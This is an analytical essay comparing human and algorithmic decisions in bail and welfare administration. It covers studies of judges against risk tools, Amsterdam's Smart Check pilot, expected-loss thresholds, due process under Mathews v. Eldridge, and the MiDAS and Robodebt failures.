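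The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later analyzed the same data and was more cautious about full automation. He made weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Automating the decisions in which judges made these mistakes was a clear improvement, but automating every decision was better or worse depending on how much weight one gives to jailing and to misconduct.

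Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated a tool that the judges never had, whereas Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had worked with one for years. These judges were in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, and the version studied was in use from 2016 to early 2020. It added up points for factors such as prior arrests and age at first arrest, and converted them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended release, with or without check-ins, in about 84% of cases. Judges often overrode it. They also saw information that the algorithm did not use, including a detailed description of the charges and any concerns that a pretrial officer had noted.

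On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. For every 1,000 people released, about 24 more missed court or were arrested than if the judges had followed the algorithm's ranking. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance when they overrode it. The abstract of the paper Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 also gives the 90% and 10% figures, and says that "most" judges' overrides were no better than random. The figures of 2.4 points and nearly 70% come from the 2023 working paper.

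The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used the extra information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and not enough to the risk factors pretrial officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the stronger judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and money.

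The study had only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people, and evidence about what makes them different is tentative. Judges might also look unskilled only because they care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. Angelova and colleagues checked this by counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, and by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar each time.

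### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and release without a deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, using the defendant's age and nine factors about criminal history. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not see it in the other 943.

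Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem with no need to extrapolate from lenient judges. Let p be the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if the judge released them without a deposit. Nobody can observe p, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The court's records show c, the share for whom the judge sets cash bail, and m, the share who commit misconduct after the judge releases them without a deposit.

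The judge has set cash bail for p − m of the people who would have committed misconduct. The rest of the cash bail, c − (p − m), went to people who would have behaved. Adding the m mistakes in the other direction gives

share of decisions that are wrong = 2m + c − p

When we subtract one group's error rate from the other's, p cancels out. Suppose that seeing the recommendation raises cash bail from 25% to 27% of cases and lowers m from 10% to 9%. The error rate then changes by 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0 percentage points. For every 100 defendants, two more get cash bail, one who would have committed misconduct and one who would not.

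In the trial, the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions. They could hardly have made a large difference, because judges agreed with the tool only slightly more often when they saw its recommendations. A trial of this size could also miss a small improvement.

No defendant in the trial had a decision from the tool alone. But when the judge and the tool agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. These are the cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

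| | Tool recommends release without a deposit | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases without a deposit** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge sets cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

In the 195 cases where only the tool favoured cash bail, the judge didn't impose it, so we can observe how the defendant behaved without it. Outcomes are missing only for the 89 cases where the judge favoured cash bail and the tool did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate limits on the difference between the judge and the tool, but not its exact size. The tool alone was significantly worse than the judge at classifying who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. It recommended cash bail for more people who would have committed no crime without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from October 2024 and current models are much more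 capable.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the release rate. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, set cash bail in about 25%, so the comparison reflects both the tool's strictness and its ability to rank defendants. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make worse decisions if its threshold is too harsh. The same scores with a more lenient threshold could give a different result.

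The weight on each error matters for the same reason. The error rate in the formula above gives equal weight to needless cash bail and misconduct by someone the judge released. Someone who thought misconduct was much worse would be less critical of the tool's strictness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that judges differ in leniency partly because they differ in which of the two errors they would rather make.

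The tools also differed. Kleinberg and his colleagues built a machine-learning model for their study, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system. But simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-Atlantic city also used a points system, and its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated model did. That city developed its tool locally, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that measured how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to commit misconduct than to one who does not. Random scores would do so 50% of the time, and these tools did so between 64% and 73% of the time. At that level of accuracy, whether an algorithm beats the local judges may depend on how good the judges are.

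The studies also measured different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates and new arrests in their main results, while the Wisconsin trial assessed each separately. Arrests depend partly on where the police are looking, and many crimes never lead to one. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates. Detaining someone also differs from setting cash bail, since some defendants pay and go free.

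The Wisconsin trial is better designed to show whether advice helps, because random assignment makes cases with and without advice comparable, which researchers in the other studies must assume. Angelova and colleagues' study is more informative about whether judges or algorithms rank defendants better, because it compares them at matched release rates. Neither study shows whether a benefits agency in another country should replace its caseworkers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think there is too little evidence to say how a tool would perform outside the place where researchers tested it, so an agency needs to run its own comparison.

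### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the model would eventually replace the caseworkers who chose which applications to investigate. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

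The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' choices, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce a model. For both the model and the caseworkers, it calculated the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. In the first test, officials ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

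The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, whereas caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. To correct the model, the data team reweighted the past cases used to train it, for example by giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had contained significant errors. The pattern of wrongful flags then changed twice.

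| | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| **Caseworkers** | Women and Dutch nationals |
| **Original model, past applications** | Men and people without Dutch nationality |
| **Corrected model, past applications** | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| **Corrected model, live pilot** | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the city's internal tests on past applications, the corrected model seemed better than the caseworkers, with a 20% improvement in accuracy. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register claimed that the model judged better than staff which applications needed investigation, and that it treated most groups more equally. But the test also had a selective labels problem. Lighthouse Reports counts the model as correct to pass over an application if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it, so the results would not show an error that both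 the model and the caseworkers missed.

The 2023 pilot used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Investigations rose but were no more likely to find a problem. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Accounts conflict on how the pilot was designed. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, which would allow a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If so, the human reviews were not independent decisions, and the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

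The pilot also didn't compare the model and caseworkers at the same flagging rate. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, so its flags included lower-scoring applications, which were presumably less likely to contain errors. If the city had considered only the highest-scoring applications, up to the number that caseworkers used to flag, the model might have outperformed the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain than the excess of flags.

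A better design would have had caseworkers choose applications without seeing the scores while the model chose an equal number from the same pile. Investigators could then have examined both sets, plus a small random sample of the applications that neither had picked, without knowing how each application had been chosen. The random sample would reveal errors that both had missed, but it would also mean investigating some people whom nobody suspected of anything.

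The project team asked for more time, perhaps another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

One could object that he held the model to a standard that the caseworkers did not meet either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to a process with biases of its own. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. But the city had a good reason to stop the model even apart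 from bias. If a model flags more people than caseworkers do and is right about the same share of them, it sends more innocent people to investigators.

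## What each error costs and who bears it

Amsterdam's model sent more innocent people to investigators, but it presumably caught more errors too. An agency can't tell from error rates alone whether that was an improvement. It has to decide how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed error before it can choose between caseworkers and software.

### When to act

The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of each error times its cost, summed. For a single claim, let p be the probability that the claimant is ineligible. Let C_FP be the cost of refusing someone who is eligible (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of paying someone who is not (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays, its expected loss is p × C_FN. Refusing is better when

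(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for refusing a claim is 50%, and the agency should do whatever is more likely to be correct. If a wrongful refusal does 10 units of harm and a wrongful payment does 2, the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%. The agency should then pay a claimant even though she is 70% likely to be ineligible, because the expected harm is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from paying her and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from refusing her. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in the other direction. A bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more.

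Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. An agency has to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal, but it doesn't have to put a price on a missed meal. The ratio can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the bank should be more suspicious of larger payments. Similarly, an agency should want stronger evidence before it refuses a claimant with no savings than before it refuses one whose partner earns a good wage.

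Less harmful actions have lower thresholds. Of every 100 Universal Credit reviews, 21 find an error and 79 are needless. If we ignore staff time, the reviews as a whole are worth making if missing an error is at least 3.8 times (79/21) as bad as a needless review. Some individual reviews may still not be worthwhile, since some claims have much less than a 21% chance of containing an error.

The formula only works if p is the true probability for the claims the agency receives, and a model's score may not be. Elkan proves how to correct a score when ineligible claims were more common in the training data than they are in practice. Suppose half the files a model learned from were ineligible, and it gives a new claim a score of 83%, or odds of 5 to 1. If only one claim in ten is really ineligible, the starting odds are 1 to 9 rather than 1 to 1, so the odds for this claim are 5 to 9, or about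 36%. An agency that used the raw score would refuse someone who is probably eligible. (The correction assumes that the training files differ from new claims only in the share that is ineligible.)

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a published dataset on German bank loans, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, and refusing one who would have defaulted costs 0. But either refusal leaves the bank with the money it already had, so the two should cost the same. In this case the mistake does not change the threshold, but it distorts the totals, so a bank could not use those figures to compare two branches with different mixes of customers.

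### Ten thousand claims

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are ineligible. Its caseworkers wrongly refuse 450 eligible people and wrongly pay 250 ineligible ones. An automated decision system would wrongly refuse 540 and wrongly pay 50. As before, a wrongful refusal costs 10 and a wrongful payment costs 2. The last two rows of the table show other options for the agency.

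| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers** | 450 | 250 | 700 | 5,000 |
| **System** | 540 | 50 | 590 | 5,500 |
| **Pay every claim** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **System with a higher threshold** | 60 | 600 | 660 | 1,800 |

The system makes 110 fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, but its expected loss is 10% higher. It wrongly refuses 90 more people, which adds 900 to the loss, and makes 200 fewer wrongful payments, which subtracts only 400. The expected losses are equal when 90 × C_FP = 200 × C_FN, so the system is better only if the loss from a wrongful refusal is less than about 2.2 times the loss from a wrongful payment.

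At these costs, the agency would do better still by paying every claim. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, both processes refuse people far too readily. Each refusal should be at least 83% likely to be correct, but only 62.5% of the caseworkers' refusals and 64% of the system's were correct. The agency can't realistically pay every claim, because the law limits the benefit to eligible people and many more ineligible people would apply once they heard about it. But it could require stronger evidence before refusing. The system does this in the last row, which is also invented. Its expected loss falls by two thirds, but an agency that chose its software by total errors would reject this setting because it makes 70 more mistakes.

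The answer also depends on whose costs count. States with high SNAP payment error rates face a federal charge, but Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation as Due Process* that there is no penalty for persistently high rates of faulty denials, even though the national rate rose by more than ten percentage points between 2019 and 2023. If a state counted only its federal penalties, C_FP would be zero for an outright refusal. The threshold would then be zero too, and the state would refuse anyone whose eligibility it doubted at all. State officials have other reasons to pay eligible people, but software tuned to reduce the penalty would push them toward such refusals.

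### Costs that error rates leave out

Delay harms people even when the eventual decision is correct. Ho and colleagues report that before the pandemic, about 90% of first unemployment payments in the United States went out within three weeks. The share fell to nearly 50% during the pandemic and did not return above 80% until 2023. At the start of the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days. In the worked example, suppose caseworkers take a month longer than the system, and each eligible person's extra month of waiting adds 0.1 to the loss, a hundredth of what a wrongful refusal adds. The caseworkers pay 8,550 eligible people, so delay adds 855 to their loss and brings it to 5,855, which is now higher than the system's.

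Some delays also turn into refusals. SNAP applicants must have an interview, but Missouri's agency had so few staff that many people could not get one. The agency then refused them because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance. A tester who checked only the case files might have marked these refusals as correct, since the files would show no interview.

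Successful appeals are a poor measure of error because many people never appeal. *Adaptable Due Process* describes welfare recipients who would have to miss work and risk their jobs to attend a hearing, and who are unlikely to find a lawyer. Lukoff, in *Mailing It In*, adds that agencies still send most notices by post, although many poor people's housing is unstable. Someone who never receives a notice can't contest the decision. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 450 people and a fifth of them appeal and win, the agency will record 90 errors. If the automated system wrongly refuses 540 people and only a tenth of them appeal and win, the agency will record 54. The system would then look better despite making more errors, because fewer people had challenged it.

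A total also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. The system wrongly refuses 6% of eligible claimants overall. Suppose 360 of its 540 wrongful refusals fall on 1,200 eligible people whose working hours change from week to week. They face a 30% chance of wrongful refusal, while everyone else faces about 2%. Expected loss is the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The agency could weight these refusals more heavily if the group is poorer, but some people will think the pattern unfair even if every refusal does equal harm. The harm can also be much greater than the missing payment. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that fraud-detection algorithms around the world have led agencies to wrongly accuse thousands of people, causing harms that include bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma.

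Finally, making the decisions also costs money. If one unit of loss is worth $100, a wrongful refusal costs $1,000, and the system's extra loss of 500 units comes to $50,000, or $5 per claim. The system then has the lower total cost if it saves more than $5 of staff time on each claim. But the treasury gets the savings, while 90 more households go without money they are owed. A legislature could spend the savings on claimants, but the system's total cost is lower whether or not it does.

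### How American courts weigh these costs

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit someone is already receiving as a kind of property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how much process the government owes. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and decided that he was no longer disabled. He could have had a hearing after his payments stopped, but he argued that he was entitled to one first. The Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

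Under *Mathews*, a court considers three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

In terms of expected loss, an extra safeguard is worth having when

fall in the probability of error × harm from the error > cost of the safeguard

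Powell discussed each part of this calculation but did not carry it out. On the harm, he noted that a claimant who eventually won would get all the missing payments, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. Still, Eldridge would have waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and a footnote cites 1965 figures showing that half of disabled workers' families had $940 or less in savings and other liquid assets.

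Powell thought that doctors' written reports were usually reliable and that a hearing would add little. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency got cases wrong. Of the claimants who appealed beyond the agency's own reconsideration, 58.6% won. Of everyone whose benefits the agency had denied, 12.2% challenged the decision successfully. About three quarters of them won at reconsideration, which typically took two months, and the rest, 3.3% of everyone denied, won at a later stage. None of these percentages includes wrongful cutoffs that were never appealed. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal.

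Hearings would take staff time, and the government would have to keep paying ineligible people until their hearings ended. Powell suggested that this money might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited. The Court ruled that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped.

The test has several gaps, some of which automation makes more serious. It requires a court to weigh the risk of error but doesn't require the agency to measure it. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it makes this weighing impossible and probably violates due process. They also show that measurement is practical. In 1978, federal auditors tested the tax authority's telephone helpline and found that about 87% of its answers were correct. When the authority later tried software that guided staff through questions, accuracy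 appeared to improve by 21%. The auditors objected that nobody had checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to fund it without more testing.

Courts also apply the test one case at a time, but a single program may decide thousands of cases. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that *Mathews* is badly suited to weighing the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic against benefits that build up over many decisions. If an expert would charge $200,000 to find out why a program refuses claims, no court would order the investigation for one claimant who had lost $2,000. If the same fault affected 10,000 people, the investigation would cost $20 per person.

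Powell wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error in the "generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Someone whose claim depends on whether officials believe her account of her pain therefore gets a procedure the government designed for people with clear medical reports. The same problem arises when errors fall mainly on one group, because a procedure can be accurate on average and still work badly for some people.

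Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objects that the Court in *Mathews* focused on questions of technique rather than value. A claimant may care about being heard even if the hearing doesn't change the outcome, and *Mathews* gives courts no clear way to count that. Expected loss has a similar problem, because someone must first decide how much weight to give each error, such as 10 for a wrongful refusal and 2 for a wrongful payment.

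### Does it matter who made the mistake?

The worked example gives every wrongful refusal the same cost, whether a caseworker or the system is responsible for it. Here is the argument for doing so:

1. What makes a wrongful refusal bad is what happens to the claimant, such as lost income, debt and distress.
2. The same refusal does a claimant the same harm whether a caseworker or a program made it.
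3. A public body should give equal weight to equal harms among the people it serves.
4. It should therefore treat a wrongful refusal by software as exactly as bad as one by a caseworker.

A lower expected loss is not enough to show that an agency should choose one process over another, because other things may matter to the choice. Even Coglianese and Lai, who favour automation that improves on the status quo, discuss separate legal duties an agency must meet, including transparency and procedural due process.

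One objection to automated decisions is that somebody should be responsible for a mistake, and a program can't explain itself, apologise or lose its job as a caseworker can. In the federal lawsuit over false fraud accusations by Michigan's MiDAS system, the plaintiffs failed to win class certification, which left only four of them. According to Ho and colleagues, an appeals court then ruled that the agency's supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

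Automation was not the only reason for this failure. Qualified immunity can also protect a supervisor who gives caseworkers a bad instruction. Coglianese and Lai think automation may even improve accountability, because a machine-learning system needs a precisely stated goal. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, since the goal can still be wrong without anyone being held accountable for it.

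An agency can meet the objection by naming an official who answers for the system. If having nobody answer for a mistake leaves the claimant worse off, for example because the mistake goes uncorrected, regulators should count that extra harm too.

Another objection is that people are owed reasons. *AI's Growing Due Process Problem* (2025) argues that current AI can't guarantee due process, because its decisions are hard to interpret and trade secrecy prevents people from examining them. On this view, governments should not use it for any decision that requires due process, however accurate it is. The argument is strong against an opaque model that refuses claims by itself, but much weaker against a fixed-rule program, which can show the rule and income figure that led to a refusal.

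Caseworkers often explain their decisions poorly too. Federal auditors score samples of each state's unemployment decisions on the fact-finding, the application of the law and the written explanation. A state passes if 75% of its sampled decisions score at least 95 out of 100, and between 2010 and 2019 states passed only 52% of the time. But bad explanations from caseworkers don't excuse bad explanations from software. If claimants have a right to reasons, every process has to provide them, and an agency should compare expected losses only among processes that meet this requirement.

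Claimants also need to be able to contest a decision. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume computer systems are infallible. If so, a wrongful refusal by software is less likely to be corrected and does more harm on average. The agency should then use a higher C_FP for the system, which is consistent with the principle of equal weight because the harms are no longer equal. Automation could also make some decisions easier to contest, for example if a claimant could correct a wrong income figure and see the result at once. Garrett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process*, reports that judges have begun to enforce due process rights against automated decisions and urges them to consider whether a system is interpretable and reliable.

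### Why people forgive software less

Many people weigh human and automated mistakes differently. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not watched it. This was true even of people who had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

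Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it among five causes of algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm's. The others are a desire for control, a moral or emotional reaction against algorithms, a belief that experts know things algorithms don't, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. They think the preference looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. It may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is better, and it isn't one when people are better. Some people instead prefer algorithms, a tendency researchers have studied less.

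A regulator that adopted the public's attitude would accept more harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a city and driverless cars would kill 60. If the regulator counts each death from a driverless car as twice as bad, it will treat the 60 deaths as 120 and keep the human drivers, and 40 more people will die each year. In general, a regulator that multiplies automated harm by k will keep a human process that does up to k times as much harm as the automated one.

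Whether regulators defer to people's objections should depend on why people object. If people don't know how well a system performs, the regulator can publish the evidence. If they believe experts notice things the software misses, the regulator can test that belief, which is sometimes true, as with the best bail judges. If they object because they can't get reasons for a decision or appeal it, the regulator should fix those problems. The desire for control matters less here. In a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, Sunstein says that preferring to decide for oneself can be perfectly rational for someone who enjoys it, but a benefits claimant doesn't decide her own claim whether an official or software handles it.

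It is also reasonable to react more strongly to a program's mistake, because a fixed-rule program that gets one claim wrong will get every identical claim wrong, while a tired caseworker's slip reveals little about her next decision. That is a reason for the regulator to investigate how many other people the fault affects and count all of them. Giving each error extra weight after that would count the same harm twice.

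Public distrust can cause harm whether or not it is justified. Coglianese and Lai advise administrators to consider whether a system will cause controversy and to plan for it. If 50 eligible people in the worked example stopped applying because they did not want software to decide their claims, and each lost as much as someone wrongly refused, the system's expected loss would rise by another 500, to 6,000. An agency should include that loss, but it needs evidence of how many people would stay away.

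## Errors that repeat across thousands of cases

The automated system in the worked example makes 590 errors in 10,000 claims, an error rate of 5.9%. That could mean about 590 errors every year, or a few hundred in most years and several thousand in a bad one. The long-run average and, if every error does equal harm, the expected loss are the same either way. But errors often do more harm when many occur in the same year. An agency with enough staff to reopen 800 cases a year can correct 590 errors promptly, while 2,800 errors would leave 2,000 people waiting until the next year or later.

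### How far the total can stray from the average

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause, such as a wrong line in a program or a bad instruction to staff. Let N be the number of claims and p the chance that any one of them is decided wrongly. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two claims. It is 0 if a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in the other no more likely, and 1 if the two are always both right or both wrong. The variance of the number of errors is

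variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The formula follows from scoring each claim 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single claim then has a variance of p(1 − p), so N claims contribute Np(1 − p). Each claim is also correlated with the other N − 1, and each pairing adds r × p(1 − p). Counting each pair in both directions gives N(N − 1) pairings, which together add N(N − 1)r × p(1 − p). The formula is the sum of these two contributions.

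If the agency decides 10,000 claims a year with an error rate of 5.9% and errors are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly error count is about 24, so the agency would make between 540 and 640 errors in nearly every year. If the correlation between errors on any two claims is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 745. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but its effect adds up because 10,000 claims contain almost 50 million pairs.

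For example, these figures could describe a system with a 90% chance of working well and making 340 errors, and a 10% chance of containing a serious fault and making 2,830. The average is still about 590 errors.

Now suppose 100 caseworkers decide 100 claims each. Errors by the same caseworker still have a correlation of 0.1, because she may misread a rule, but errors by different caseworkers are uncorrelated. Each claim is then correlated with 99 others instead of 9,999, so 99 replaces N − 1 in the formula and the standard deviation falls to about 78. These caseworkers are no more accurate than the software, but much less likely to make 2,830 errors in a year.

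The software's range is wide only because nobody knows yet whether it has the fault. An agency that checked a few hundred randomly chosen decisions could easily tell an error rate of 3.4% from one of 28.3%. Correlated errors therefore increase both the danger of using an untested system and the value of testing it.

### Time to detection

How much damage a shared fault does also depends on how long it lasts:

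harm before correction = error rate × volume × time to detection

Multiplying volume, in decisions per month, by the error rate and the number of months before a fault is found gives the number of wrong decisions, which an agency can multiply by the cost of each. At 10,000 claims a month and an error rate of 5.9%, a fault produces 590 wrong decisions if it is found after one month and 14,160 if it is found after two years.

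Random checks can considerably shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. If a fault affects 3% of claims, an official who checks 100 random decisions a month has a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected claim in the first month. If it affects one claim in a thousand, the chance is only about 10%, so a fault confined to a small group can last much longer. The official also has to recognise the error, which she won't do if she checks the decision against the same wrong rule.

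The formula works only if an agency acts once somebody has found the fault. In Michigan and Australia, people outside the agency were complaining while the errors continued, so the relevant period lasted until officials switched the process off.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to find fraud and impose penalties. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with attorneys. MiDAS searched employers' and claimants' records for signs of fraud and sent a questionnaire to each person it flagged. The questionnaire went to a mailbox on the benefits website, which people who had stopped claiming might have had no reason to check. Recipients had ten days to answer before a letter told them the agency had charged them with fraud. After a 30-day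 appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| | Cases reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Program alone** | 40,195 | 85% |
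| **Program, then an investigator** | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row implies that the program alone made about 34,000 wrongful findings, or roughly 1,550 a month over the 22 months. The better-known 93% figure comes from an earlier review of only 22,427 of the 53,633 flagged cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

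"Wrong" has a narrow meaning in these figures. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. They might still have had to repay the money, but they should not have faced a fraud penalty. The agency was reviewing its own conduct, so its account may call for some caution.

Investigators may not have caused the drop in the error rate from 85% to 44%, because the state did not assign cases at random and those that reached an investigator may have contained more real fraud to begin with. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with some staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone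 who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff involvement did little for these claimants, because the findings still rested on the averaged wages.

MiDAS also had a major problem importing data, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, the $47 million system often accused people without all the necessary information.

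Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had seen a big increase in fraud cases around the time the new system started. Patterson, one of the accused, spent $2,000 he had saved for his taxes on an attorney, and a judge found no evidence of fraud. Michigan Public published the report in July 2015, and the agency stopped making automated fraud findings the following month.

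Correcting the earlier findings took much longer. The state finished its review in August 2017 and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Plaintiffs in a class action over MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). An agency can stop a faulty program in a day, but people who lost their tax refunds in 2014 still have to wait for the agency to find their cases and repay them.

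### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging, on a much larger scale. The government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed social security overpayments. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Most of the following account comes from the commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

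Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an employer's total for a longer period, sometimes a whole year. The scheme divided that total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A$500 in all 26 fortnights. If benefits start to fall once income passes A$150, the calculation shows an overpayment in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, although she was entitled to every payment. Averaging is reliable only when a person's income is steady throughout the period the employer reported.

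The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had matched its records with tax data for years, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted each recipient, and asked employers for details if the difference remained unexplained. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If a recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, the system averaged her income and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

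The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, about 52 times the old rate of review. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of cases could therefore be expected to produce a debt that was probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

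Lawyers warned the government about averaging before the scheme began and several times afterwards.

| | What the lawyers advised | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2014** | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set policy, doubted that averaging was consistent with the legislation | The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed |
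| **Early 2017** | An in-house lawyer said averaging was possible "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case | The department gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating, and at first withheld the 2014 advice |
| **August 2018** | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
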